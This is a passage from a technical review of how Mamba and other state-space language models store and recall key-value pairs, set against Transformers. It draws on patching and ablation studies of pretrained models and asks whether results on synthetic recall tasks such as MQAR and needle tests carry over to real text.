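For example, they trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. They also trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, then tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately past 50 letters. A single wrong letter counted as failure, which makes the drop look sharper. Lack of space can't explain the drop, because a string of 1,000 letters carries about 4,700 bits,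 which would fit into 147 numbers of 32 bits, and a single Mamba layer with $D = 768$ and $N = 16$ keeps 24,576 numbers.

Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues address this gap in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025). The idea behind such a measure is to ask how small a state could be and still do the same job. For one channel of an SSM on a given text, the recurrence amounts to a matrix that turns inputs into outputs:

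$$H_{ts} = C_t^\top (A_t \cdots A_{s+1}) B_s$$

The block of this matrix with inputs $s$ before a given position and outputs $t$ at or after it describes everything the channel carries across that position. The block's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, is the smallest number of slots that could reproduce the same outputs.

For example, suppose a channel has 16 slots that all decay at the same rate, and every token uses the same $B$. Each slot then holds a multiple of the same sum, so one slot could replace all 16 and the rank is 1. If $B$ and $C$ vary with the token, the rank can reach 16. If a very large $\Delta$ erases the channel's state at the chosen position, the rank is close to 0 for any $N$. Since Mamba's settings depend on the input, the rank can differ between texts.

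Measuring this rank could help explain why small recurrent models failed on four pairs among distractors even though they could store 32 pairs without them. A low rank just before the query would mean the models had left most of their state unused. A high rank would be harder to interpret, because the state could be full of distractors instead of the right pairs. Researchers would then need to decode the state, or intervene on the tokens that wrote to it, to find out which pairs it holds.

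## Does the same mechanism appear in pretrained Mamba?

A model pretrained on text learns many things at once, across dozens of layers, and might copy in a different way from a toy model. The toy results suggest four predictions about it:

1. The short convolution carries a key forward, either one position to its value or two positions to the token after the value.
2. The state stores each pair as a separate term in a sum.
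3. One layer both binds the pair and retrieves it.
4. Removing that layer's recurrence destroys copying.

The studies below cover models with 130 million to 8 billion parameters. Most were not designed to test these predictions, and two of the most useful appeared before Arora and colleagues' toy experiments.

### Where pairs enter the state

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the toy task in *Towards Universality*, using a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters. They gave it random sequences of the form A B ... A, where the model should predict B, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. They used path patching, a kind of interchange intervention that lets a replaced activation affect the output only along chosen paths. They took the replacement activations from a run with a different token in place of B, and measured the change in B's logit, its score before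 conversion to a probability.

Replacing layer 17's state just before the second A lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points. If the other scores stayed the same, an 8-point drop would cut the odds of B about 3,000-fold. Replacing layer 20's state had a much smaller effect. Most other layers had almost none, although replacing layer 12's state lowered the score by about 2 points at the two longest distances.

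Wang and colleagues then patched the input to layer 17's recurrence at one position at a time. Only patching at the token after B had much effect, lowering the score by 9 to 17 points, while patching at A or B changed almost nothing. Finally, they patched the vectors that enter the convolution. Replacing B's vector lowered the score by 9 to 15 points, and in a separate test that changed A, replacing A's vector lowered it by 8 to 11.

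So the convolution brings A and B together at the token after B, and the recurrence stores them there. This matches the late binding in nearly all of Arora and colleagues' toy models and also shows how the value moves, which they had to infer. It does not match the two-token circuit of Koren and colleagues.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a similar delay in a larger model, with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Their task uses prompts such as "Ann, Ben and Carl went to the shop. Carl and Ann gave a book to". The correct answer is "Ben", the only name that appears once, and the model answers such prompts correctly about 96% of the time. The task requires copying from context, but it is not associative recall because the prompt gives no key for Ben.

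The delay first appeared in a comparison between what each token writes to layer 39's state and the state at other positions. The similarity stood out one token after each name. This was only a correlation, and an earlier layer could have produced it by moving the names before layer 39.

To test whether an earlier layer had moved the name, they patched each weight of layer 39's convolution separately. If an earlier layer had moved it, the information would have come through the weight on the current token. It came through the weight on the previous token, so layer 39's own convolution makes the shift. For names that span several tokens, the only evidence is the correlation, which shows the shift after the name's first token.

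The convolution in this model also effectively spans three tokens instead of four, because its weight on the token three steps back is always zero. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to a likely bug in the training code. Three tokens would still be enough to bind A and B at the token after B. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the 130-million-parameter model has the same fault. If it does, late binding doesn't depend on a fourth token.

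Wang and colleagues found the same one-token delay on the name task in their smaller model. Neither team knows why the delay arises. It appears both in models trained only on key-value pairs and in models trained on text, so it probably comes from the architecture or the way it trains rather than from the format of the toy task.

### Are the pairs stored linearly?

Mamba reads its state linearly by design. If each pair also adds its own term to the state, an experimenter should be able to replace one pair with another without changing the rest.

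Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested something close to this. They averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence over 50 to 100 examples of each name at each position in the sentence, taken one token after the name. In a new prompt, they subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable but worked much less well for the two names in the second sentence.

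The paper concludes that the layer's recurrence represents names linearly. The experiment establishes this for the recurrence's input, but it is less certain that the state also represents names linearly. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the same vector as $x_t$, so the edit changed what the layer wrote, where it wrote it and how strongly. The state could have changed in a complicated way even though the edit to the input was a simple addition.

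Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measured how small changes to the state affect the model's final layer, averaged this over 1,000 text prompts, and used the result as a fixed linear map from states to words. They then looked for intermediate concepts that a model needs to reach an answer. For example, a prompt might ask which country lies north of the US state where the Space Needle is, so the model has to work out the Space Needle's location.

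In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, the state revealed such concepts better than the residual stream (the running vector that each block adds to) on all six types of task. On arithmetic with several operations, the state scored 0.795 and the residual stream scored 0.460, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A linear map can therefore recover a good deal of information from the states of pretrained models. But it recovered concepts that the models had inferred, and the test did not measure whether the state associated one arbitrary token with another. Editing the state was also less successful than reading it. When Wang and Reid changed an intermediate concept, the models often output that concept instead of the answer that should follow from it.

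Koren and colleagues decoded the state of their linear layers into a table of pairs, but none of these studies did the same for a pretrained model. The nonlinearities and the many surrounding layers would make this harder, but swapping one pair's term for another would directly test the prediction.

### One layer or two?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, layer 17 carries out the whole mechanism. The patching results make it unlikely that an earlier layer did the binding by copying A to B's position. When the researchers changed A, nearly all of the effect came through the vector at A's position, and replacing the vector at B lowered the score by at most 1.5 points.

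The name task also has a bottleneck, at layer 39, but that layer is not enough on its own. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from passing prompt-specific information between tokens by feeding its convolution the activations from a prompt with a different name. They then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers.

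Some of this help is probably identifying which names occur twice. The recurrence's input for a name differs between its first and second mention. Layer 39's convolution doesn't reach far enough back to distinguish the two mentions, so an earlier layer must have compared them. Key-value recall doesn't require this step, so the result is only weak evidence against a one-layer circuit for recall.

The best evidence for a two-layer mechanism comes from Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They studied three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer; Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba trained on text; and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B.

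To answer with a letter, a model has to connect the right option with its label. Bick and colleagues found that all three models do this in two stages:

1. **Gather.** A head in one layer collects the tokens of each option at the option's last token, usually the line break.
2. **Aggregate.** A head in a later layer, reading from the final position in the prompt, picks out the line break that belongs to the right option.

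Mamba has no attention, but its output is also a weighted sum of earlier inputs, so the researchers could plot and restrict those weights as they would for an attention head. For the original Mamba, "head" here means a single channel.

They cut each model down to the layers it needed for MMLU, kept only a few heads in the last two of those layers, and then removed each stage. Random guessing on MMLU is right 25% of the time.

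| Model | Heads kept (gather, aggregate) | Both stages | No gather | No aggregate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1, 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4, 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Removing either stage reduced the Transformer to guessing. The paper describes a similar collapse in all three models, but the recurrent models still scored 36% to 42% with one stage missing. They seem to have another, less effective way of finding the answer. The remaining layer might do some of the binding and retrieval by itself, as in the toy circuit, but the experiment doesn't test this.

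The recurrent heads are also less precise. Their weights change smoothly from token to token, so a gather head picks up tokens from neighbouring options, and an aggregate head picks up tokens next to the relevant line break. In a version of Llamba whose layers were each trained separately to imitate Llama's, MMLU accuracy was 33%. Putting Llama's original layer 17 back raised it to 50%, while restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. Replacing just one head in layer 17 raised accuracy from 33% to 44%. In Zamba-2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, this stage happens mostly in the attention heads. Its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9% when the researchers disabled aggregation in nine of them.

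Gathering and aggregating resemble the two-block solution that a toy Mamba without a convolution learned on Associative Treecall, not the one-layer circuit from MQAR.

Bick and colleagues suggest that Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they trained shallow models on synthetic tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a one-layer circuit in a model pretrained on text. The distance between the tokens to be joined may matter more. In a random pair, the key and value are adjacent. A short option such as "A. WPA" takes five tokens including its line break, so a four-token filter at the line break misses the label A by one token, and in longer options the label is even further away.

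The two studies also differ in model size, and a multiple-choice question requires the model to judge which option is correct and copy its letter. Llamba is weaker evidence than Falcon-Mamba because it was trained to imitate a Transformer layer by layer, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's. Running Wang and colleagues' test on Falcon-Mamba would show whether a single model uses one layer for adjacent tokens and two for longer passages.

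Bick and colleagues also describe these heads as part of a general retrieval mechanism. When they removed the two MMLU heads from Llama one at a time, recall from a list of 20 key-value pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The evidence is weaker for Llamba, where none of the three heads needed for MMLU ranked among the 50 that mattered most for recalling key-value pairs.

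### How similar are the models overall?

Wang and colleagues argue that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm, with Mamba's convolution in place of the previous-token head. They also compared the two architectures more broadly using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into more interpretable features. For each feature in a Transformer called Pythia, they found the Mamba feature that correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts.

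Many of the closest matches were simple features that respond to a single token, and two features can respond to the same text but affect the output differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a much less favourable comparison, with activation similarity of 0.78 but functional similarity of only 0.23. The patching results are therefore better evidence of a shared algorithm than the matching features are.

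### What happens when the recurrence loses information?

Layer 17's state clearly matters for induction in the 130-million-parameter model. But Wang and colleagues replaced the information in that state and measured the score of one token; they didn't remove the recurrence or report how often the model still copied correctly. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed layer 39, and the probability of the right name fell sharply, but removing the layer also removed its convolution and output gate.

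In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) came closer to intervening on the recurrence alone. They tested Falcon-Mamba-7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba on lists of short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by a query such as "Mike likes". The models recalled the first and last statements best and the middle ones worst.

To explain why early statements were recalled well, the researchers looked for channels whose content decays very slowly. They multiplied each slot's decay factors over the whole list and selected the channels in which more than 70% of slots kept at least 70% of their content. These channels were rare and clustered in particular layers, with the most in layer 17 of Falcon-Mamba.

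They then set the decay factors of these channels to zero at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, but doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they had to intervene on more layers to get a strong effect, so its memory of early items seems to be spread across more layers.

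This is good evidence that early recall depends on what these channels retain. It doesn't show that they hold the bound pair, because the same result would follow if they held only the name "Sara" or some information about where the list began. The random control is also weaker than it looks, since most random channels would have lost the first statement by the query anyway. A more specific test would be to wipe the slow channels at the fifth statement and check whether only the fifth answer gets worse.

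Decay played little part in the toy solutions to MQAR, but it matters far more in the two Mamba-2 models that *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested, which have 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model was given a person's name, then a long phone book, and then asked for that person's number. Since the name comes first, the model can ignore every other entry and doesn't need a large state.

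The models still did poorly on long phone books. Adding the label "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Yarden and colleagues then took the step sizes $\Delta_t$ for the ten digits of the phone number from a run with the label and inserted them into a run without it, which raised accuracy almost to the labelled level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unlabelled level. Multiplying the ten step sizes by a constant could push accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

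The models can therefore store and retrieve the number if they write it strongly enough. Without the label, information that an entry is relevant takes nearly ten layers to build up in the token's representation, and the step sizes reflect it only several layers later. By then, the number has already passed through some of the layers that should have stored it.

When the researchers swapped the step sizes in more and more layers, starting from the first, accuracy rose gradually across a range of early and middle layers. No single layer accounted for most of the gain. Although the task differs from MQAR, with the query first and ten digits in each value, the result doesn't suggest a single bottleneck like layer 17 or 39.

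### How far to trust a localisation

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, give a reason for caution about results that rest on ablation. They identified the heads in Mamba-2 whose step sizes respond most strongly to the start of a text. A 2.7-billion-parameter model retrieved a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text in all 30 trials before they silenced these heads, and in none afterwards. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads did no harm.

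The evidence does not establish that these heads store the hidden fact. A second set, which shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions near the start of a text, though Jiang and Zhang did not report a retrieval test for it. In the original Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, retrieval also failed completely when they silenced a control set of channels that were not specialists but had similarly strong step-size activity.

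Silencing a component can therefore stop retrieval even when other components also matter or the model stores the answer elsewhere. This limitation applies to the gather and aggregate heads, which Bick and colleagues found mainly by zeroing them, although their experiments also showed that a few heads were enough for most of the accuracy. The findings about layers 17 and 39 are more secure because they come from swapping specific information between prompts.

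The two studies disagree about $\Delta$ less than they might seem to, because they tested it differently. Jiang and Zhang disturbed the input-dependent part of $\Delta$ only in selected heads and found that this barely changed the model's predictions near the start of a text and at line breaks. Yarden and colleagues could decide the outcome by changing $\Delta$, but they changed it in every head at the exact tokens the model had to remember.

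### Copying is not the same as knowing

A model can also produce the right word from a fact it learned in training, as when a prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in and never mentions Seattle. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used a method developed for Transformers to locate such facts in Mamba. According to Jiang and Zhang's summary, they traced the facts to layers in the middle of the network. We can't infer from that result where Mamba stores pairs it has just read, even if some of the same layers are involved.

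Bick and colleagues tried to test retrieval and knowledge separately. Removing both retrieval stages from the cut-down Falcon-Mamba reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing but left its average on six knowledge benchmarks at 37%. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because guessing would average about 33% on those benchmarks.

A test on a complete model, Llamba-3B, is more informative. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in this smaller relative of Llamba-8B cut its MMLU score from 52.5% to 41.3%, while its knowledge average fell only from 63.8% to 63.1%. The heads that help find a letter in the prompt are therefore at least partly separate from whatever holds the model's knowledge. In Llamba-8B, disabling 30 heads barely affected either score. Bick and colleagues attribute this to retrieval being spread across many weak heads, but they chose which heads to disable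 by their effect on key-value recall, so they may also have missed the ones that matter for MMLU.

### Which predictions held?

| Prediction | Result in pretrained models |
|---|---|
| The convolution carries the key forward | Held. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the key and value meet at the token after the value. |
| The state stores each pair as a separate term | Not tested for pairs. Names behave linearly in the input to one layer's recurrence. |
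| One layer binds and retrieves | Held for adjacent random tokens in the 130-million-parameter Mamba. Failed for multiple-choice questions in Falcon-Mamba and Llamba. |
| Removing that layer's recurrence destroys copying | Not tested in this form. Replacing what the state holds has a large effect, but removing retrieval heads gives mixed results. |

The first prediction has the best support, because two teams confirmed the one-token delay by intervening on different models. Whether the third holds seems to depend on what the model has to join.

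One experiment could test the last prediction and help with the third. Researchers could give a large pretrained Mamba random key-value pairs, some adjacent and some separated by filler, and block the recurrence of one layer at a time while leaving its convolution intact. If adjacent pairs rely on a one-layer circuit, blocking a single layer should stop the model from recalling them. Recalling separated pairs should depend on at least two layers.

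## Do results on the synthetic tasks carry over to language models?

Results on the synthetic tasks correctly predict that language models with attention recall much more from their context than those without it. They are much less reliable for predicting how much a particular SSM will recall from text, or which of two SSMs will recall more.

### Recall and the gap to attention

The claim that associative recall matters for language modelling comes from the study that introduced MQAR. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models used five types of architecture and had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The attention models predicted the text best, and the researchers wanted to know which words accounted for their advantage.

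To test whether the synthetic results carry over to language models, the researchers first had to identify tokens that a model could predict by recall. They counted the second token of any two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same text. If an article mentions "Tim Rice" twice, the second "Rice" counts. Sequences such as "of the" also repeat, but a model can learn those in training, so the researchers left out any that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data. The remaining recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text.

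With about 360 million parameters, the models had these perplexities:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV (an early version) | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on the other tokens and lost only on the recall tokens.

The share of the gap due to recall is the difference in log perplexity on the recall tokens, times their share of the text, divided by the difference on all tokens. For a Hyena model with 158 million parameters, the difference on recall tokens was 0.84. These tokens make up 6.4% of the text, so they contribute 0.054, enough to account for the entire overall difference of 0.052. The study puts the average share across the attention-free models at 82%, but this figure is approximate. For the larger Hyena in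 the table, the study lists a share of 98%, while the formula gives about 65% from the perplexities shown here.

Attention models kept their advantage in recall as the other models got larger. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while a Hyena model 20 times its size had 3.43. On a partly synthetic test, RWKV models of up to 7 billion parameters got sharply worse as the number of queries grew, but attention models did not.

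Sorting tokens this way can't prove that recall is the cause, because rare repeated pairs might be hard for some other reason. In an experiment that gives better evidence, the researchers modified fewer than a tenth of the layers in a model with fixed filters, adding a component that linked tokens only where a pair repeated. This was enough for the model to overtake the Transformer on the Pile.

All these architectures came before Mamba, so the 82% figure does not describe it. Newer models may have no perplexity gap left to explain. Lahoti and colleagues trained several models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same text, and Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 10.47, against 10.51 for the Transformer. Yet on FDA, a test of extracting facts from regulatory documents, the Transformer scored 58.4 and Mamba-2 scored 23.7. Recall tokens are a small part of ordinary text, so a model can offset poor predictions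 on them with better predictions on other tokens. Perplexity alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a modern SSM recalls.

### Lists of random pairs in pretrained Mamba-2

Koren and colleagues tested four pretrained Mamba-2 language models, with 370 million, 780 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on a task close to single-query recall, without extra training for it. Each prompt listed random pairs, with a string of eight letters as the key and a five-digit number as the value, and ended by repeating one of the keys. The model answered correctly if its most likely continuation started with the right number. They used 30 random lists of each length.

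Recall fell in every model as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but the three smaller ones did not rank consistently by size.

The researchers say this trend is qualitatively the same as in their toy models, and that they still have to establish whether their scaling law transfers to language modelling. The decline in recall with longer lists is weak support for the law, since nearly any theory of limited memory predicts it, and this experiment did not test how recall depends on $N$, $D$ and $K$ together. The models differ in depth as well as width, and each key and value takes several tokens, which the law does not cover.

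Taken literally, the law even predicts that these models have a large enough state to store many pairs. The smallest has a width of 1,024 and $N = 128$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single layer of that size should recall about 2,800 pairs with 98% accuracy, and the model has 48 layers. Spreading each pair over several tokens would lower this number. But a list of 2,800 pairs would then take up tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the texts these models trained on. If recall accuracy drops on much shorter lists, state size is unlikely to be the main reason.

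### Teaching a converted model to recall

Boesch and Wee found that small recurrent models could learn to recall pairs among distractors once training varied the distance to the query. To test this remedy on larger models, Boesch, Wee and Stranzl (2026), in *DreamingGoose*, converted two Qwen3 Transformers, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They replaced every attention layer with a delta-rule recurrence that includes decay and trained the new layers to imitate the old ones. They then made the models read in both directions and fill in masked tokens. Like Mamba models, the converted models have a fixed-size state.

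The original Transformers answered between 34% and 58% of queries correctly on lists of 4 to 16 pairs. The converted models answered none correctly, and further training on masked text did not help.

This doesn't show that a recurrent language model of this size can't recall. The first stage of conversion used only 12 million characters of Wikipedia text, in sequences of 256 tokens. On new text from the same source, the 8-billion-parameter model's top prediction matched the Transformer's only 54% of the time. The model had lost much of its general ability, and it may have lost recall for the same reason.

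The team then mixed recall exercises into the training, with ordinary text between the pairs and the queries. As in the toy experiments, the maximum distance between a pair and its query grew either on a fixed schedule or only while accuracy stayed high enough.

| Model | How the distance grew | Accuracy in each run | Accuracy on tokens not used in the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Fixed schedule | 0%, 0%, 55% | 0% |
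| 1.7 billion | With accuracy | 97%, 98%, 97% | 0% |
| 8 billion | With accuracy | 90%, 78%, chance | 0% |

So the remedy also worked in larger models, and the schedule mattered there as it had in the toy models. The failed run may only have needed more time, since the two successful runs at that size began to learn after about 6,500 and 11,000 steps, and training stopped at 16,000. The better of those two could also recall from lists of 32 pairs, although it had trained on lists of at most 16.

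The last column shows a limit that the toy experiments did not. The exercises used 64 frequent tokens as keys and 64 others as values, and every model scored zero when Boesch and colleagues tested it on tokens outside these sets. Guessing would score about 2%, so the models were not even producing plausible values.

Memorised pairs can't explain this result, because it also appeared in a run where no pairing stayed fixed. In that run, the team drew new keys and values for every batch from a pool of 128 tokens. The model recalled pairs within the pool with 39% to 92% accuracy, depending on the list length and distance, but still scored zero outside it. It had learned to bind arbitrary pairs, but only for tokens it had been trained on.

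A toy model is usually trained on MQAR with its whole vocabulary, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether it could recall a new token. The compressed codes in the linear Mamba circuit suggest why a model might fail, because nothing in training would lead it to learn suitable codes for tokens that never appear in a recall exercise. This explanation is plausible for the converted models too, though the team did not look for such codes.

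A wider pool might remove the limit, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would, because with 512 tokens the model had not begun to learn when training stopped.

### Common, predictable and rare tokens

Pretraining on text gives a model practice with its whole vocabulary, but far more with some words than others, whereas MQAR usually draws its tokens with equal probability. In text, a model can also often guess the next word without having stored it.

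Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, examined what pretrained Mamba models keep from their input. They ran a text through a model with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and copied its final memory, including the contents of the short convolution, into a second Mamba. They trained only this second model, the decoder, to write out the original text, and scored the overlap between its output and the original from 0 to 100.

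For the smallest model, the score was 98.6 on passages of 4 tokens, about 66 on passages of 256 tokens, and 0.5 on 256 random number tokens. In news text, the decoder left out 51% of the numbers with the smallest model and 23% with the largest. It omitted names of organisations more often than any other type of name.

Rarity may be part of the reason. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each determiner (such as "the") appeared about 16,000 times. Hossain and colleagues describe this as an association, and some categories don't fit it. After numbers, punctuation was among the types of token most often omitted with the largest model, although each distinct punctuation token appeared more often on average than each distinct verb or adjective.

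The decoder also complicates the comparison. It is a language model trained on the Pile, so it can restore many common words from the surrounding text even if the state has lost them, but it can't do this for random numbers. The near-total failure on sequences of numbers may also be partly due to the decoder, because it was trained on states produced by ordinary text. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors could account for some of the omissions.

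Lack of space is again an unlikely explanation, because 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry only about 4,000 bits. Pretraining rarely rewards a model for keeping a long run of unrelated numbers, so the model may never learn to.

Scores on random pairs can therefore overstate or understate how well a language model recalls text from its context. A toy model trained only on random pairs learns to store every pair, which pretraining does little to encourage. A pretrained model that fails on random letters and digits, as in the Mamba-2 test, might still recall an ordinary name or phrase from the same distance.

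### Cues in the format of the task

A model can also do well on MQAR by relying on where the pairs are. In the standard task, the table always comes at the start. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on three versions, with the pairs at the start, at the end or scattered through the sequence. They tested each trained model on all three:

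| Pairs in the test | Trained with pairs at the start | Trained with pairs at the end | Trained with scattered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| At the end | 15.4% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| Scattered | 22.4% | 54.1% | 81.0% |

The model trained on the standard format was nearly perfect on that format but failed in most cases when the pairs moved. You and colleagues calculated how strongly one of its late layers drew on each earlier position, and found that the layer still drew mainly on the start of the sequence. In another test, the same key appeared in four places with four different values. Models trained with the table at the start mostly returned a value from the first quarter of the pairs, while those trained with it at the end tended to return one from the last quarter.

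You et al. attribute such shortcuts partly to the short convolution, which lets only a few neighbouring tokens influence the step size $\Delta$ within a layer. They added a module of about 4 million parameters that gives $\Delta$ information from tokens further back. This raised the score on one task with densely packed information from 0 to 80.5.

The choice of training data made a large difference even without the module, as the last column of the table shows. Information appears in many places in text, so this shortcut would help a pretrained model less. The result is more a warning about toy models than about pretrained ones, because a model can score perfectly on the standard task while recalling well only from the beginning of its input.

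Value length also mattered. A model trained on one-token values scored zero on two-token values, while a model trained on two-token values scored 99.8% on one-token values. You and colleagues see this as reliance on a simple template. However, the first model was never trained to produce a second token, so it could have failed even if its state contained the whole value. A Transformer trained the same way might fail too.

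Names, dates and phone numbers usually take several tokens, and text often separates a label from its value. The study that introduced MQAR counted only repeats of two consecutive tokens as recall, which excluded most of these cases. Its researchers note that language models also need to match looser patterns, such as a pair of words and its synonyms. The 6.4% figure therefore probably underestimates how often text requires recall.

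Good performance on MQAR, where each key is right next to its value, is also weak evidence that a model can recall pairs whose key and value are separated. Pretrained Mamba models seem to need a second layer for separated pairs.

### Do synthetic and real-text rankings agree?

Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 and several other models on retrieval from real text and on synthetic retrieval tasks. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The six real-text tests included answering questions about passages and extracting facts from web pages or documents. The synthetic tests were "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the model has to find one item hidden in a long filler text.

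Mamba-3 has a basic version and one called MIMO, which does more computation at each update without enlarging the state. Gated DeltaNet is a delta-rule model with decay. Averaging the published scores gives:

| Model | Six real-text tests | Three needle tests, 2,048 tokens | Three needle tests, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.6 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 37.4 | 90.1 | 53.0 |
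| Gated DeltaNet | 35.8 | 87.4 | 61.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 35.2 | 80.3 | 29.1 |
| Mamba-3 basic | 35.1 | 92.3 | 57.7 |

At 2,048 tokens, the Transformer scored highest on both the needle tests and the real-text tests, but the recurrent models ranked differently on the two. Among them, basic Mamba-3 had the best needle score and the lowest real-text average, although that average was too close to Mamba-2's for the difference to mean much. On one needle test, basic Mamba-3 scored 95.4 and Mamba-2 scored 53.8, but on extracting facts from web pages, Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and Mamba-2 scored 30.7.

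At 4,096 tokens, the Transformer drops from first place to last. The researchers suggest that its position encoding may not work beyond the length it trained on. This ranking therefore depends on how well a model handles unfamiliar lengths as well as how much it can recall.

The comparison does not include MQAR. A needle test is closer to the induction-heads task than to MQAR because the model has to find only one item. A test with many pairs might predict the real-text results better. The real-text average also includes trivia questions, which a model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training. The gap between the Transformer and the recurrent models is widest on the two extraction tests, where the answers have to come from the text.

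MIMO has the same state size as basic Mamba-3 but improved both of those scores, from 28.5 to 36.3 on web pages and from 23.4 to 29.3 on documents. Its average on the needle tests was slightly lower. So a change to the update can improve recall from text without a larger state, and someone using only the needle tests would have missed the improvement.

The mismatch between needle scores and fact extraction is even clearer in hybrids with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. Lahoti and colleagues added an extra normalisation step to one of these hybrids. At 4,096 tokens, its three needle scores rose from 36, 9 and 9 to 100, 96 and 57, but its score for extracting facts from documents fell from 65.9 to 52.4.
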